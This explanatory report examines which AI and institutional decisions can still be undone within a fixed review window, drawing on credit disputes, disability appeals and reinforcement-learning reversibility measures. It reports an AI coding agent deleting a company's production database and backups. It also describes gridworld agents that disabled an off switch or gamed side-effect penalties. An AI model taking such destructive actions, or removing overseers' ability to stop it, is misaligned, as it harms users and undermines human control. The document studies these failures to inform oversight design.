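# Which AI decisions can still be undone after a fixed human review window

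## What a review window is and what counts as undoing a decision

A review window is the fixed time within which a person can stop, contest or correct an automated decision. US credit bureaus and benefit agencies have used such windows for decades, and lawyers now propose them for AI agents, programs that carry out tasks on their own. What a window can achieve varies widely. When a bureau lists a stranger's unpaid loan in someone's credit file, that person can dispute it, and the bureau has about a month to check and remove it. In April 2026, an AI coding agent deleted the production database and backups of PocketOS, a company whose software runs car-rental businesses. The deletion took nine seconds, according to *AI Coding Agent Deletes PocketOS Production Database and Backups in 9 Seconds* (2026), an entry in the OECD's register of AI incidents, so nobody could have reviewed it while it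 ran.

### Windows before and after the action

A review window can run before or after an AI decision takes effect. In a pre-execution hold, the system chooses an action, then waits a set time so that a person can step in. In a dispute window, the decision is already in force, and there is a set time for the affected person to object, for the institution to answer, or both.

Engineers distinguished between human review before and after a system acts long before AI agents existed. Sheridan and Verplank (1978), in *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators*, introduced a scale of ten levels of automation, from a computer that offers no help to one that acts and ignores the human. The FAA's *Automation* (2003), a chapter of the US aviation regulator's human factors standard, reproduces a version of the scale. The levels include systems that act only once the user approves, systems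 that give the user a limited time to veto an action before they take it, and systems that act and inform the user afterwards.

If the reviewer doesn't respond, the action never happens under an approval rule but goes ahead under a veto rule. A veto rule therefore treats silence as consent, even when the reviewer is asleep or has two hundred other requests open. For tasks with greater uncertainty and risk, the FAA advises that automation do no more than suggest a preferred option, which rules out a veto timer.

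Shneiderman's *Human-Centered Artificial Intelligence* (2020) calls the ten-level automation scale "mind-limiting" because it treats more automation as less human control, when a designer can aim for a lot of both. The scale also doesn't account for whether an action can be undone, so a ten-second veto period ranks the same for renaming a file as for wiping a disk.

If the affected person doesn't object during a dispute window, the decision stands. If the person objects and the institution doesn't answer, the outcome depends on the rule. Under the U.S. Code's *Procedure in case of disputed accuracy*, a credit bureau must delete or modify a disputed item it cannot verify, so a lender's silence tends to help the borrower. In the US disability system of the early 1980s, by contrast, a benefit cut usually stayed in force however long the appeal took. One federal court tried to change that default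 across a state by ordering interim payments to claimants who had no reconsideration decision or hearing within 180 days of asking for reconsideration. According to a 1984 Social Security Administration ruling, the Supreme Court found that Congress knew about the delays and had repeatedly declined to impose mandatory deadlines.

The case for holding an AI agent's actions for review before they take effect rests on the actions that later review cannot repair. The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), the privacy regulator for EU institutions, regards live supervision as potentially the most consequential kind of oversight. Its *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025), as quoted in Radical Compliance's *Keeping Humans in the AI Loop*, describes live supervision as the "critical window" in which an operator can still intervene before an output takes effect. *AI Agents Under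 EU Law* (2026) also calls for real-time intervention where an agent's actions are irreversible, with confirmation prompts before high-impact steps and undo functions where technically feasible.

Holding an action for review can make an agent less useful. *Regulating AI Agents* (2026) points out that oversight can be burdensome enough to undermine the reason for using an agent, which is that it works unattended. As a partial solution, *AI Agents Under EU Law* proposes suspending only the steps that need the held action's output and letting the rest continue. Once the reviewer has decided, the system re-evaluates the suspended steps against current conditions before running them, because a step that made sense before a two-hour hold may no longer make sense after it.

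### The time to review and the point of no return

The review window set by a statute or product manual is only part of the delay people experience. The full delay, called the time to review, runs from the decision to its correction. In that time, someone has to notice the decision, file an objection, wait for a reviewer, get a ruling, and see it carried out.

People can notice a problem too late on any timescale. The FAA standard cites research on critical functions, whose malfunction can cause a system to fail unless someone attends to it immediately. A user who monitors such a function separately can respond within a second. A user busy with another task takes several seconds, and the system can fail in that time. An error in a credit file may go unnoticed for months if the first sign of it is a refused loan.

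Filing an appeal takes strength and information that people may lack at the time. James Chilicky, one of three claimants in the U.S. Supreme Court case *Schweiker v. Chilicky* (1988), was in hospital recovering from open-heart surgery when he learned that the government no longer considered his heart condition disabling. He did not appeal. About a year and a half after his payments stopped, he applied again and was awarded benefits, with one year of back payments. His claim to the other six months was apparently still pending when the case reached the Court. In the first year of the review programme that ended his benefits, half of the people who lost theirs appealed. Some of the rest had presumably recovered, but others may have been in Chilicky's position.

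Those who did appeal typically waited 9 to 18 months, according to Justice William Brennan's dissent in the same case. One ruling does not always settle the matter. George Eldridge, a disabled former railway labourer and delivery driver, had lost his benefits three times by the time his case came before the U.S. Supreme Court in 1975. His lawyer told the justices that in each of the first two rounds, Eldridge lost a reconsideration on paper and then won at an oral hearing.

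People most easily forget the step of carrying out the result. A credit bureau has five business days after finishing its check to tell the consumer the outcome. It notifies lenders who already received the wrong report only if the consumer asks it to and names them.

The point of no return is the moment after which nobody can restore the earlier situation at acceptable cost. Review can restore that situation only if the time it takes, T, is shorter than P, the time from the decision to the point of no return.

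Suppose a borrower learns of a wrong item on her credit report when a lender turns her down, 60 days after the item appeared. She takes ten days to write to the bureau. The bureau takes the full 45 days the statute allows when a consumer sends further relevant information, and the result takes another week to reach her. T is then 122 days, and the familiar 30-day limit is only about a quarter of it. If the house she hoped to buy went to someone else on day 65, even an immediate answer to her letter on day 70 would have been too late.

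P is often hard to know in advance, and the institution and the affected person may disagree about what counts as an "acceptable cost". The speed of an action is a poor guide to P. According to PocketOS's founder, Jer Crane, the deletion was a single command to the company's hosting provider, so nobody could have stopped it partway. Yet The Verge's *PocketOS maker says an AI agent "deleted our production database in 9 seconds"* reported that the data eventually came back. *Regulating AI Agents* expresses doubt that either kill switches or rollbacks will work reliably on agents, but each fails for a different reason. A kill switch is useless once the deletion has finished, whereas a rollback may still work days later if a copy of the data survives.

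A pre-execution hold shortens the total time needed to catch and reverse a decision, because nobody has to wait for arrears or contact earlier recipients of a report. The reviewer has to notice the request, judge it and stop it before the hold ends. Until then, there is nothing to undo because the decision hasn't been carried out.

### Record, restoration and compensation

Officials usually count a decision as reversed when they change it on appeal, but a reversal can leave people in very different positions. The institution may have only changed its record. It may have put the person back where he or she would have been without the decision, which is restoration, or given something of value for a loss that nobody can restore, which is compensation.

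Eldridge's case shows the difference between reversing a decision and undoing its effects. After both hearings, the agency corrected its record, restored his benefits and paid him what he had missed, months late. But he had also lost his home to foreclosure and his furniture to repossession, and the family was sleeping in one bed. "He can't go buy his house back once it's been foreclosed," his lawyer told the U.S. Supreme Court. Nobody returned the house or compensated him for losing it.

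It is less certain than the lawyer first suggested how much of this the benefit cut caused. Under questioning, he agreed that the foreclosure would have happened anyway, then said he had misunderstood and that continued benefits would have kept up the house payments. When asked whether the lower court had made any finding on this, he replied that the case there had concerned only the agency's procedures. The example helps distinguish the outcomes, but it is weak evidence of what a wrongful cut does to a family.

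The Court ruled against Eldridge in 1976. The majority reasoned that a claimant who eventually wins receives full back pay, so his only stake is in receiving the money without interruption. The justices accepted that the wait, then more than a year, could cause significant hardship, but they thought a disabled worker was more likely than a welfare recipient to have other means of support. Their reasoning holds only if back pay restores nearly everything the claimant lost.

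Twelve years later, in *Schweiker v. Chilicky*, the U.S. Supreme Court acknowledged more frankly that months without the income on which a person depends for necessities "cannot be fully remedied" by back benefits. The claimants wanted damages for emotional distress and for the food and shelter they had gone without. They argued that this harm bore no relation to the dollar amount withheld, which fairly describes why a lump sum does not make up for a missed year. The majority still refused, holding that Congress had designed the remedies for wrongful cuts in detail and that courts should not add one it had left out. Brennan answered that Congress had never debated such a remedy, so its silence could not amount to a decision to leave these injuries uncompensated. The claimants received their benefits but no compensation for the months without them.

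The same gap exists outside welfare. Deleting a wrong item restores a credit file, but it does not reopen a loan application that a lender has already refused. PocketOS's database was recovered, but its customers had still gone 30 hours without the service.

### Harm at a moment and harm that builds up

Some harms happen at a specific moment, such as when a tenant is evicted or a message goes out and people read it. A review that ends even an hour before an eviction can prevent the harm entirely, but once the eviction has happened, it is too late to prevent any of it.

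Lost income is different because it grows with each day of delay, so a faster review always reduces the loss. In *Leschniok v. Heckler* (1983), the Ninth Circuit, a federal appeals court, wrote of the hardship that falls on claimants and their families "each and every day". A veterans' appeals court cited the passage in 2008, along with other rulings on why late payment is an incomplete remedy.

The two kinds of harm are connected. Missed mortgage payments pile up month by month until the lender forecloses. Before foreclosure, back payment of benefits with some interest might have repaired most of the damage. In *Schweiker v. Chilicky*, the claimants went without benefits for 7 to 19 months. Some people who lost disability benefits in those years also lost Medicare, the public health insurance that came with them, and so went without adequate medical care, which a later payment could not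 make up for.

Shortening a review therefore reduces some harms more reliably than others. If an agency cuts its wait from twelve months to nine, every wrongly refused claimant loses a quarter less income, but the agency saves only the homes that lenders would have taken between the ninth month and the twelfth. A suspension, which keeps the decision from taking effect while review is pending, protects against both kinds of harm for as long as it lasts. Congress introduced one for disability benefits in 1983 as a temporary measure.

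### Why credit files and benefit appeals

AI agents are new, so much of what we know about fixed review windows comes from older systems. Federal law has given Americans the right to dispute items in their credit files since 1970. It required the credit bureau to recheck a disputed item only "within a reasonable period of time" until a 1996 amendment set a fixed number of days. Benefit appeals are another older system with records to draw on. Between March 1981 and April 1984, about 200,000 people wrongly lost disability benefits and later got them back, according to a Social Security Administration figure that senators cited in debate.

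People or fairly simple software made most of these decisions. The records are therefore evidence of how review windows work, including who files, how long they wait, and what can still be saved by the time a ruling comes, but not of how often AI systems err. They also come from slow-moving institutions. Within a minute, an AI agent can make dozens of further decisions based on a mistaken one, while a benefit agency rarely makes even one.

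## Formal measures of whether an action can be undone

Measuring whether an action can be undone requires deciding what counts as undoing it, how likely that must be and how long it may take. Researchers in reinforcement learning, where a program learns by trial and error from rewards, have proposed precise definitions since at least 2012, partly because a robot that breaks itself stops learning until a person resets it. They tested most of their measures on toy worlds and simulated robots, so the work is more useful for its definitions than as evidence about real decisions.

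### States, actions and the way home

Most of the measures model the world as a Markov decision process, which has a set of states, each a full description of the world at one moment, and a set of actions. For every state and action, the model gives the probability of each possible next state. These probabilities depend only on the current state and action, not on anything earlier (this is what "Markov" refers to). Each step also gives the agent a reward, a number whose total it learns to maximize. A policy is a rule for choosing an action in each state.

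A crude model of a credit error needs only four states, defined by whether the borrower's file contains a wrong item and whether a loan has been refused. In this model, undoing an action means returning to the state before it. If no loan has been refused, a successful dispute undoes the error by returning the borrower to a clean file. If a loan has already been refused, the dispute cleans the file but leaves the refusal in place, so the borrower cannot return to the original state. If the model left out the loan, the same dispute would count as a complete undo.

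Moldovan and Abbeel (2012), in *Safe Exploration in Markov Decision Processes*, made the ability to return home a condition of safety. Most learning algorithms of the time assumed an ergodic world, in which some policy leads from any state to any other, so the agent can eventually recover from any mistake. That assumption fails for most physical systems. A crashed helicopter, for example, can't take off again. Moldovan and Abbeel therefore set a weaker condition, under which a policy is safe if an agent recalled partway through its exploration could follow a return policy back to its home state with a probability of at least δ, a number the user picks. Setting δ at 0.95 means accepting up to a 5% chance that the agent never gets home.

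The recall represents a reviewer stepping in, and the definition doesn't require knowing in advance when that will happen. But it sets no limit on how long the return can take, so a return that takes a year counts as much as one that takes a minute.

Two of Moldovan and Abbeel's counter-examples apply beyond robots. In one, a safe policy and an unsafe policy take the same action in the same state but differ in how often the agent repeats its moves. A list of permitted actions would not be enough to keep the agent safe. In the other, the agent is in one of two equally likely worlds but doesn't know which, and each world has a different way back. Moldovan and Abbeel count the trip as unsafe even though a way back exists in both worlds. A technician who knows that one of two backups is sound, but has time to try only one, is in the same position.

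They also proved that deciding whether any safe policy exists is NP-hard in general, meaning that no known method stays fast as the problem grows. Their algorithm instead enforces a stricter condition that is easier to compute, but this rules out some safe policies.

In *Leave no Trace*, Eysenbach, Gu and colleagues (2017) trained two policies together, one to do the task and one to return the environment to its starting state. Before each action by the task policy runs, the program estimates how well the reset policy could restore the starting state afterwards. If the reset policy earns 1 for a successful reset and 0 otherwise, this estimate is the probability that the reset will succeed. When the estimate falls below a threshold, the program cancels the action and the reset policy takes over. This is in effect a pre-execution hold with a program as the reviewer.

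In a small gridworld, a board of squares on which the agent moves, raising the threshold from 0 to 0.4 cut the number of manual resets by 78% without increasing the number of steps the agent needed to solve the task. A simulated robot that pushed a puck learned somewhat more slowly than with the standard method but reached the same reward with half the manual resets. *Leave no Trace* also classifies a state as irreversible when the reset policy has failed N times in a row. Eysenbach and colleagues point out that these failures don't prove that no policy could have got back. Under this rule, "irreversible" means that this agent has not found a way back yet. *When to Ask for Help* (2022) uses a learned estimate of irreversibility to decide when a robot should call a person.

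Even a well-calibrated threshold leaves some risk, which accumulates over many actions. *REVERSAL-BENCH* (2026) shows that an agent that is never reset will eventually become trapped if it cannot completely avoid irreversible hazards. If each action has a 1 in 1,000 chance of leading to a state the agent cannot leave, the probability that it has avoided all such states after 1,000 actions is 0.999^1000, or about 37%.

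### Reachability, and the world to compare with

Reachability is how easily, if at all, an agent can get from one state to another. Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018), in *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*, define it as

R(x; y) = max over policies of E[γ^N]

where N is the number of steps the agent takes to get from state x to state y, E is the average over chance, and γ is a discount factor between 0 and 1. If the agent never arrives, N is infinite and the term is 0. With γ set to 1, R is the probability of ever arriving under the best available policy. With γ below 1, every step of delay lowers the score. At γ = 0.97, a certain return in 10 steps scores about 0.74.

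Because the formula takes the maximum over policies, it scores a decision as though the most capable possible person were trying to reverse it. The person affected may do less. James Chilicky, for example, did not appeal the loss of his disability benefits. Reachability is therefore an upper limit on what a review can restore.

Krakovna and colleagues wanted an agent that avoids needless damage without a list of everything it must not break. At each step, they subtract a penalty from the reward, equal to a weight β times the deviation of the current state from a baseline state. With a suitable β, the penalty outweighs the reward for saving a few seconds by walking through a vase, but not the large reward for making an omelette. A flat ban on irreversible actions would be too strict, because the agent has to break eggs to make the omelette.

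The obvious deviation measure is unreachability, 1 − R, which shows how hard it is to get back to the baseline. The trouble is that it reaches its maximum of 1 with the first irreversible act. An agent that has broken one vase pays no more for breaking another ninety-nine. Relative reachability corrects this by looking at every state in the model:

RR = average over all states s of max(R(baseline; s) − R(current; s), 0)

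Suppose a world has ten states, all certain to be reachable from the baseline, and there is no discounting. Under relative reachability, an action that closes off one state scores 0.1 and an action that closes off six scores 0.6. If the baseline is among the states each action closes off, unreachability is 1 for both.

The box gridworld was designed to test this difference. A box blocks the agent's way to a goal. The agent can push it down into a corner, where it is permanently stuck, or take a slightly longer path and push it to the right. Both pushes are strictly irreversible, because even if the agent pushes the box back from the right, the agent ends up on the other side of it. With the unreachability penalty, the agent took the short path and pushed the box into the corner under every baseline. With relative reachability, it took the longer path and scored close to the best possible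 result.

*Conservative Agency via Attainable Utility Preservation* (Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli, 2019) generalised the idea by replacing the list of states with a set of reward functions, each representing a goal someone might have. For each goal, the method compares the most reward an agent could collect from the baseline with the most it could collect from the current state, then averages the absolute differences across goals. The motivation is similar to that for a review window. People may realise only later that they gave the agent the wrong goal, and if its actions have by then made the right one unattainable, "correction is futile" (Turner's thesis, *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence*, 2022). In small gridworlds, penalising these differences produced cautious but effective behaviour even with randomly generated goals. *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable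 Oversight* (2026) extends the method by adjusting the weight of the penalty while the agent runs, with a guarantee on the long-run rate of undesirable outcomes.

The choice of baseline causes as much trouble as the choice of measure. Krakovna and colleagues built the sushi gridworld to show what goes wrong when the baseline is the world's starting state. A conveyor belt carries a dish of sushi towards a hungry customer while the agent walks to a goal square. The agent can get there equally fast with or without knocking the dish off the belt. The starting state can't be restored once the customer eats the sushi, so agents with a relative reachability or attainable utility penalty using this baseline learned to knock the dish off the belt first. They scored 0 on a scale where 1 is the desired behaviour, while an agent with no penalty scored 0.8.

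A second baseline is the world as it would be if the agent had done nothing since the start. This is close to the legal idea of restoration, and George Eldridge's lawyer struggled with the same comparison when the justices asked about the foreclosure. In the vase gridworld, though, this baseline had a perverse effect. A vase is heading for the end of a belt, where it will break, and the agent earns 50 points for lifting it off. The vase would have broken if the agent had done nothing, so under several versions of the penalty, the agent lifted it off, collected the points and then put the vase back on the belt to break, as it would have in the baseline.

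The third baseline avoids both behaviours by using the state the world would be in if the agent had skipped only its latest action. Each action is then penalised once, when the agent takes it. But this method can miss delayed effects. Suppose the agent puts an intact vase on the belt. One moment later the vase is still whole, so the comparison shows no damage. By the time the vase breaks, the baseline also includes a vase on the belt, so it breaks there too and the agent is never penalised.

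Krakovna and colleagues solve this by running the model forward from both states while the agent does nothing. If the vase breaks two steps later in one future but not the other, the difference is added to the penalty for putting the vase on the belt. They compare the two futures at every later moment, giving distant moments less weight. Turner and colleagues had compared them at a single later moment, which is simpler but misses any harm after that moment.

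The vase on the conveyor belt shows how an outcome can become irreversible without further action by the agent. Someone can lift the vase off during the first step, but two steps later it is too late to save it. A benefit cut that leads to foreclosure works the same way, because the lender acts without any new decision by the agency. A measure that checks only the state just after the decision would classify the cut as harmless.

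With the third baseline, both relative reachability and attainable utility avoided all three kinds of bad behaviour. Results were worse in an experiment where the agent could disable an off switch that would otherwise stop it before it reached its goal. Under the do-nothing baseline, agents penalized only for losses of reachability or attainable utility disabled the switch, while agents penalized for changes in either direction left it alone. Disabling the switch probably increases what the agent can reach, so a penalty on losses doesn't discourage the agent from taking away the reviewer's ability to stop it.

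These results come from boards with only a few squares. The exact calculation needs the reachability between every pair of states and a perfect simulator of what would happen if the agent did nothing, and neither is available for a bank or a welfare office. Doing nothing can also be a bad baseline. If an agent driving a car on a winding road did nothing, the car would crash and any coffee in it would spill, so the agent would not be penalized for spilling the coffee while driving safely. Relative reachability also gives every state the same weight. Krakovna and colleagues suggest adding weights for the states people care about, but someone would have to choose those weights.

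### Judging from the order of events

When a world has too many states for such calculations, one can instead observe which events never happen in reverse. Rahaman, Wolf and colleagues (2019), in *Learning the Arrow of Time*, trained a program to give each state a number that tends to rise as time passes. Breaking a vase raises the number, and breaking a hundred raises it about a hundred times as much.

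The program learns different things depending on whose behaviour it watches. *Learning the Arrow of Time* gives the example of a practitioner of kintsugi, the Japanese art of repairing broken pottery. In a record of that person's working day, vases go from broken to whole, so a program trained on it could learn that broken vases become whole over time. Rahaman and colleagues therefore train on random behaviour, which is unlikely to repair a vase but also explores complicated environments poorly.

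Grinsztajn, Ferret and colleagues (2021), in *There Is No Turning Back*, train a program to guess which of two states from a recording came first. If two states always appear in the same order, an irreversible step probably lies between them. The precedence ψ(s, s′) is the probability that state s′ comes after state s. A value near 1 means that things go from s to s′ and don't come back, while a value near 0.5 means that both orders are common. To judge an action that leads from s to s′, they check ψ(s′, s), the probability that the old state appears after the new one. A value near 0 suggests that the action can't be undone.

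*Learning to Undo* (Sorstkins, Tariq and Bilal, 2025) restates the formula with the order of the states reversed, so that ψ(s, s′) counts the cases in which s′ came *before* s. It still treats a value near 1 as a sign that the step from s to s′ is irreversible, which fits the 2021 definition but not the restated formula. The error does not affect the results because the experiments use a different test.

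A deeper weakness of precedence is that it describes only what happened in the recordings, not what could have happened. For example, if nobody in a set of records appealed a refusal, every refusal would look final. *REVERSAL-BENCH* adds that a state followed by itself looks the same forwards and backwards, so the method cannot distinguish a resting agent from a stuck one.

### Getting back within K steps

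A review window sets a deadline, but none of these measures includes one. Grinsztajn and colleagues had already defined a version that does, called K-step reversibility, which is the probability of returning to the earlier state within K steps of an action. One of their examples uses Sokoban, a puzzle in which the player can push boxes but not pull them. Undoing a certain push takes at least 17 moves, because the player has to walk around the box and push it from other sides. That push is therefore irreversible when K is 10 and perfectly reversible when K is 20.

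Sorstkins and colleagues estimate this probability by keeping a list of pending records. Suppose K is 2 and the agent takes an action at step 100. The program adds a record of the state the agent was in, the action it took and a deadline of step 102. At each later step, it compares the agent's current state with the states on the list. If the agent is back in the recorded state by the deadline, the program labels the record 1 and removes it. If the deadline passes first, the program labels it 0.

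Each label then updates a running average for that state and action. In the experiments, the new average is 99% of the old one plus 1% of the label. If the average starts at 0.1, one timely return raises it to 0.109, while one failure lowers it to 0.099. After many attempts, the average settles near the share of attempts in which the agent got back in time.

This measure is the closest formal match to a fixed review window. An open record is like an open dispute, and a return even one step late does not count. K is counted from the action, so it has to cover the whole time to review, not just the credit bureau's 30 days. The case of the borrower whose correction took 122 days would fail the test at any K shorter than that. The running average also reflects how the agent actually behaved, including any failure to try to return, whereas reachability assumes the best possible policy.

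A deadline can change which of two actions counts as more reversible. Suppose that after action A the agent always returns to its earlier state, but needs 31 steps. After action B it returns in one step with probability 0.3, and otherwise never. Without a deadline, A is more reversible, but with a 30-step deadline the agent has a 0.3 chance of undoing B and no chance of undoing A.

| Measure | Action A | Action B |
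|---|---|---|
| Reachability without discounting | 1 | 0.3 |
| Reachability with γ = 0.97 | 0.39 | 0.29 |
| K-step reversibility with K = 30 | 0 | 0.3 |

Without a deadline, A is the safer choice. A discount factor γ of 0.97 narrows the gap, because 0.97^31 is about 0.39, but A stays ahead unless γ falls below roughly 0.96. With a limit of 30 steps, A becomes the worse action, but with a limit of 31 its score is perfect again. If a step is a day, a legislature that extends the window from 30 days to 31 reverses the ranking without changing B's score. Both kinds of score are valid. Discounting suits harm that builds up over time, such as lost income, and a hard limit suits harm that happens at a particular moment, such as an eviction.

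*Learning to Undo* tests the method in two standard toy problems, with 100,000 attempts for each type of agent. In CliffWalking, the agent crosses a small grid beside a cliff. It loses one point for each step and 100 for a fall, which also sends it back to the start. In Taxi, the agent must collect a passenger and deliver them to the right place, and it loses 10 points for each illegal pick-up or drop-off. Unlike an ordinary learner, the new agent is penalized for actions with low K-step reversibility. It also has a rollback, which returns it to where it was before a step if that step turns out far worse than it had estimated.

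In CliffWalking, falls dropped from 2.2 per attempt to 0.004, and the average score improved by 55%. In Taxi, illegal actions fell from 110 per attempt to 0.07 and the score improved by 66%, but the share of completed deliveries dropped from 99.4% to 98.5%.

Sorstkins and colleagues then removed the parts one at a time and found that all of the benefit came from the rollback. An agent with rollback alone did slightly better than the full version in both problems. An agent with only the reversibility penalty did slightly worse than the ordinary learner, with about 8% more falls. The reversibility measure, which corresponds closely to a review window, therefore did not improve safety in these problems.

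The penalty was probably misled in CliffWalking because an agent that falls lands at the start and can walk back to the square it fell from. In terms of states, the fall is fairly easy to undo, and the lost 100 points are not part of the state. Sorstkins and colleagues blame frequent resets and loops in which the agent stays put. The choice of K did not help settle what reversibility means either, because the best values, 2 in CliffWalking and 0 in Taxi, were those that gave the highest game score.

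The rollback resets the simulator to its previous state, so it is not a model for undoing actions in the outside world. With rollback alone, the agent triggered it 2.4 times per attempt in CliffWalking, where the ordinary learner fell 2.2 times, and 110.3 times in Taxi, where the ordinary learner took 110.2 illegal actions. The agent apparently kept making about as many mistakes, and the simulator kept reversing them. *Learning to Undo* acknowledges that such a reset can be hard to provide in real systems. *Revisable by Design* (2026), which deals with agents built on language models, usefully distinguishes between an agent's memory, which a program can always cut back to an earlier point, and the outside world, which it can roll back only in part.

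### Getting back within a budget

Under a deadline alone, all returns to the earlier state that happen in time count as equally good, even if one takes a click and another requires lawyers. Canonaco, Pozanco and Borrajo (2026), in *Cost-Sensitive Reversibility of Non-Deterministic Actions*, instead consider the cost of the return. Their model, which comes from automated planning, differs from a Markov decision process only in that it lists the possible outcomes of an action without giving their probabilities.

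An action is k-bounded reversible if someone can undo it at a cost of at most k. Weak reversibility requires every outcome of the action to have a way back that costs at most k if each step goes well. Strong reversibility requires a plan that guarantees the return and costs at most k even in its most expensive run.

Their running example is a shopping agent that has put an item in the user's cart and now places the order. Each step costs 1, except that returning a delivered item costs 10. If the order has not shipped, the agent cancels it, searches for the item again and puts it back in the cart, for a total of 3. If the order has shipped, the agent must return the item before repeating the search and putting it back in the cart, for a total of 10 + 1 + 1 = 12. Placing an order is therefore weakly reversible within a budget of 12, the smallest budget that covers both cases.

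The guaranteed cost has no upper limit because the item may sell out just as the agent tries to put it back in the cart, and the agent may have to search again any number of times. If an outcome that stays possible must happen eventually, the agent will succeed, but nobody can say at what cost. Putting an item in the cart, by contrast, is strongly reversible at a cost of 1. Canonaco and colleagues propose that an agent should be free to take actions with a small guaranteed cost and should ask a person before taking any others.

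The endless loop arises only because the definition of "back" requires the item to be in the cart again. A user who just wants the order gone needs a cancellation at 1 or a return at 10, and neither involves a loop. Someone who designs a review window also has to choose whether to restore the exact earlier situation or only the part that people care about.

The example also shows why the point of no return depends on an "acceptable cost". If the user would pay up to 5 to reverse the purchase exactly, the point of no return is when the item ships. If the user would pay 15 and accept the risk that stock is unavailable, shipping only raises the price of reversing the purchase.

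Canonaco and colleagues' budget is a cost, but it can fairly naturally be interpreted as time. If each step's cost is measured in days, k is the number of days the reversal takes. The budget still leaves out the days before anyone notices the order and objects, during which the warehouse ships it. A slow review therefore delays the start of the reversal and also makes the reversal itself take longer.

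*Cost-Sensitive Reversibility* classifies 1,871 actions from standard planning problems by whether they can be undone. For 900 of them, the method found a way back from every outcome if things go well. Of these, 383 had a guaranteed return at a limited cost and 506 had one at an unlimited cost. Another 158 were irreversible from every state, and the tests could not classify the remaining 813. These proportions are weak evidence about actions in general, since 504 of the 506 unlimited-cost cases come from a single problem. The search also considered only some of the possible routes back, so a less costly or safer one may exist. Still, the gap between 900 and 383 is a reason to be wary of any product that labels an action "reversible" without specifying whether the return is possible or guaranteed.

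### What a state leaves out

All these measures compare states, and a state contains only what the modeller put into it. Adding more detail does not solve the problem. If the state included the date and everyone's memories, no action would ever be reversible, because the earlier date could not be restored. Someone has to decide which differences matter before applying the measures.

Other people are hard to capture in such a description. The only other person in the gridworlds is a customer who eats whatever reaches him. Real people respond to a decision and then to its reversal. An employer who reads a false criminal record may withdraw a job offer and hire someone else, and may remain wary of the applicant after the record is corrected. The models also leave out people's memories of being frightened or humiliated by a mistake that was later corrected.

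Undoing a decision can also harm people who had no part in it. *Can You Undo It?* (2026), which sorts AI agents' actions into five classes of reversibility, gives the example of an edited file. A saved copy makes the edit recoverable, but restoring that copy can erase what a colleague has written since. Similarly, a court that returned a foreclosed house to its former owner would have to take it from whoever had bought it. The longer the review takes, the more of this later work and ownership would be lost in a reversal. None of the scores for returning to the old state subtracts other people's losses unless the modeller has included them.

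Finally, a state can look restored when it is not. When a credit bureau deletes a wrong item, its file returns to what it was before the error, but a lender who bought the report a week earlier still has the version with the error. A model that covers only the bureau's file omits the lender's copy, so it shows the error as fully undone.

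## Models of how delay in review decides what can be saved

For a review window to prevent the harm of a wrongful decision, three things have to happen. Someone has to contest the decision, the reviewer has to correct it, and the correction has to come before the point of no return. A simple model multiplies the three chances:

share of wrongful harm prevented = c × r × 2^(−T/h)

Here c is the chance that someone contests a wrongful decision, r is the chance that the reviewer then corrects it, and T is the time to review in days. The half-life h is the number of days in which half of the decisions that can still be undone become irreversible. The model is an illustration, and the values of c, r and h below are invented.

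The last factor depends heavily on the half-life, h. After 30 days, about 5% of cases are still reversible if h is 7 days, 79% if it is 90 days and 94% if it is 365 days. For the borrower whose correction took 122 days, the chance that the decision was still reversible would be 39% if h were 90 days.

Suppose one in ten people harmed by a wrongful decision contests it, and reviewers correct four in five of those decisions. With a half-life of 90 days and a ruling on day 30, the window prevents 0.10 × 0.80 × 0.79, or 6.3%, of the harm. Halving the delay to 15 days raises this to 7.1%, and even an instant ruling would raise it only to 8%. Doubling the contest rate to 20%, with the delay still at 30 days, raises it to 12.7%.

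With a half-life of 7 days, speed matters more. The window prevents 0.4% of the harm under the starting assumptions, 0.8% if the contest rate doubles and 1.8% if the delay is halved. Cutting the delay by one half-life prevents as much harm as doubling the contest rate. That isn't possible for a 30-day review of cases with a 90-day half-life, because the whole delay is shorter than one half-life.

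The formula assumes that cases become irreversible at a steady rate, which suits a large mix of cases better than a single case with a fixed date, such as an eviction. It also assumes that everyone is equally likely to object. If the people who lose most quickly are also the least able to file an objection, as James Chilicky was in his hospital bed, the review window saves less than the formula predicts.

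### More cases than reviewers can decide

Suppose an office receives 100 objections a day, and its five reviewers work a combined 40 hours a day. A careful check takes 30 minutes, so they decide 80 cases a day and the backlog grows by 20. Little's law, which *Flow-by-Flow* (2026) applies to the review of AI output, gives the expected wait as the backlog divided by the number of cases decided per day. After 30 days, the backlog is 600 and a new objection waits 7.5 days. After 120 days, the backlog is 2,400 and the wait is 30 days. From then on, the office misses a 30-day deadline on every new case.

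To keep up without hiring anyone, the reviewers have to spend 24 minutes on each case instead of 30. Bartolucci and Vivo (2026), in *Queue & AI*, assume that each extra minute of checking catches fewer errors than the one before. If reviewers catch 80% of wrongful decisions in 30 minutes, a curve of that shape implies that they would catch 72% in 24 minutes. If arrivals doubled to 200 a day, the reviewers would have 12 minutes per case and catch 47%.

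Whether the backlog or the hurried check loses more cases depends on the half-life. With a 90-day half-life, a careful ruling after a 30-day wait saves 0.80 × 0.79, or 63%, of the contested cases, while a hurried ruling on the same day saves 72%. With a 365-day half-life, the careful ruling after the same wait is better, saving 76%. But the backlog keeps growing, and after about seven months the wait passes 52 days, which makes the hurried ruling better even with the longer half-life.

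An office that can't speed up every review can still choose which ones to speed up. If the share of cases that can still be reversed halves every 7 days, ruling on every case on day 30 leaves 5% of them reversible. Ruling on half of them on day 2 and the other half on day 58 has the same average delay but leaves 41% reversible, nearly all of them in the fast group. A published average review time is therefore a poor guide to how much harm a review window prevents.

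Waits grow long well before arrivals reach capacity, because cases come in bunches and some take much longer than others. Bartolucci and Vivo use a standard formula for a single queue:

average wait = ρ/(1 − ρ) × (1 + v)/2 × average time per case

where ρ is the share of time the reviewers are busy and v measures how much the time per case varies. Take one reviewer who needs 30 minutes on average, with v equal to 1. The average wait is two hours if she is busy 80% of the time, nine and a half hours at 95% and about 50 hours at 99%. These waits hardly matter in a 30-day dispute window. In a pre-execution hold that lasts ten minutes, most requests would time out before she opened them.

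An institution might let AI draft rulings to shorten the queue. In one of Bartolucci and Vivo's examples, AI drafts cut the average human time per case from 60 minutes to 51, but an occasional missed error later takes a long time to repair. Their numbers imply that with one new case every two hours, the average wait rises from 33 minutes to 42. With nine cases every ten hours, it falls from about five hours to three, because the time saved per case matters more than the repairs when the office is nearly overloaded.

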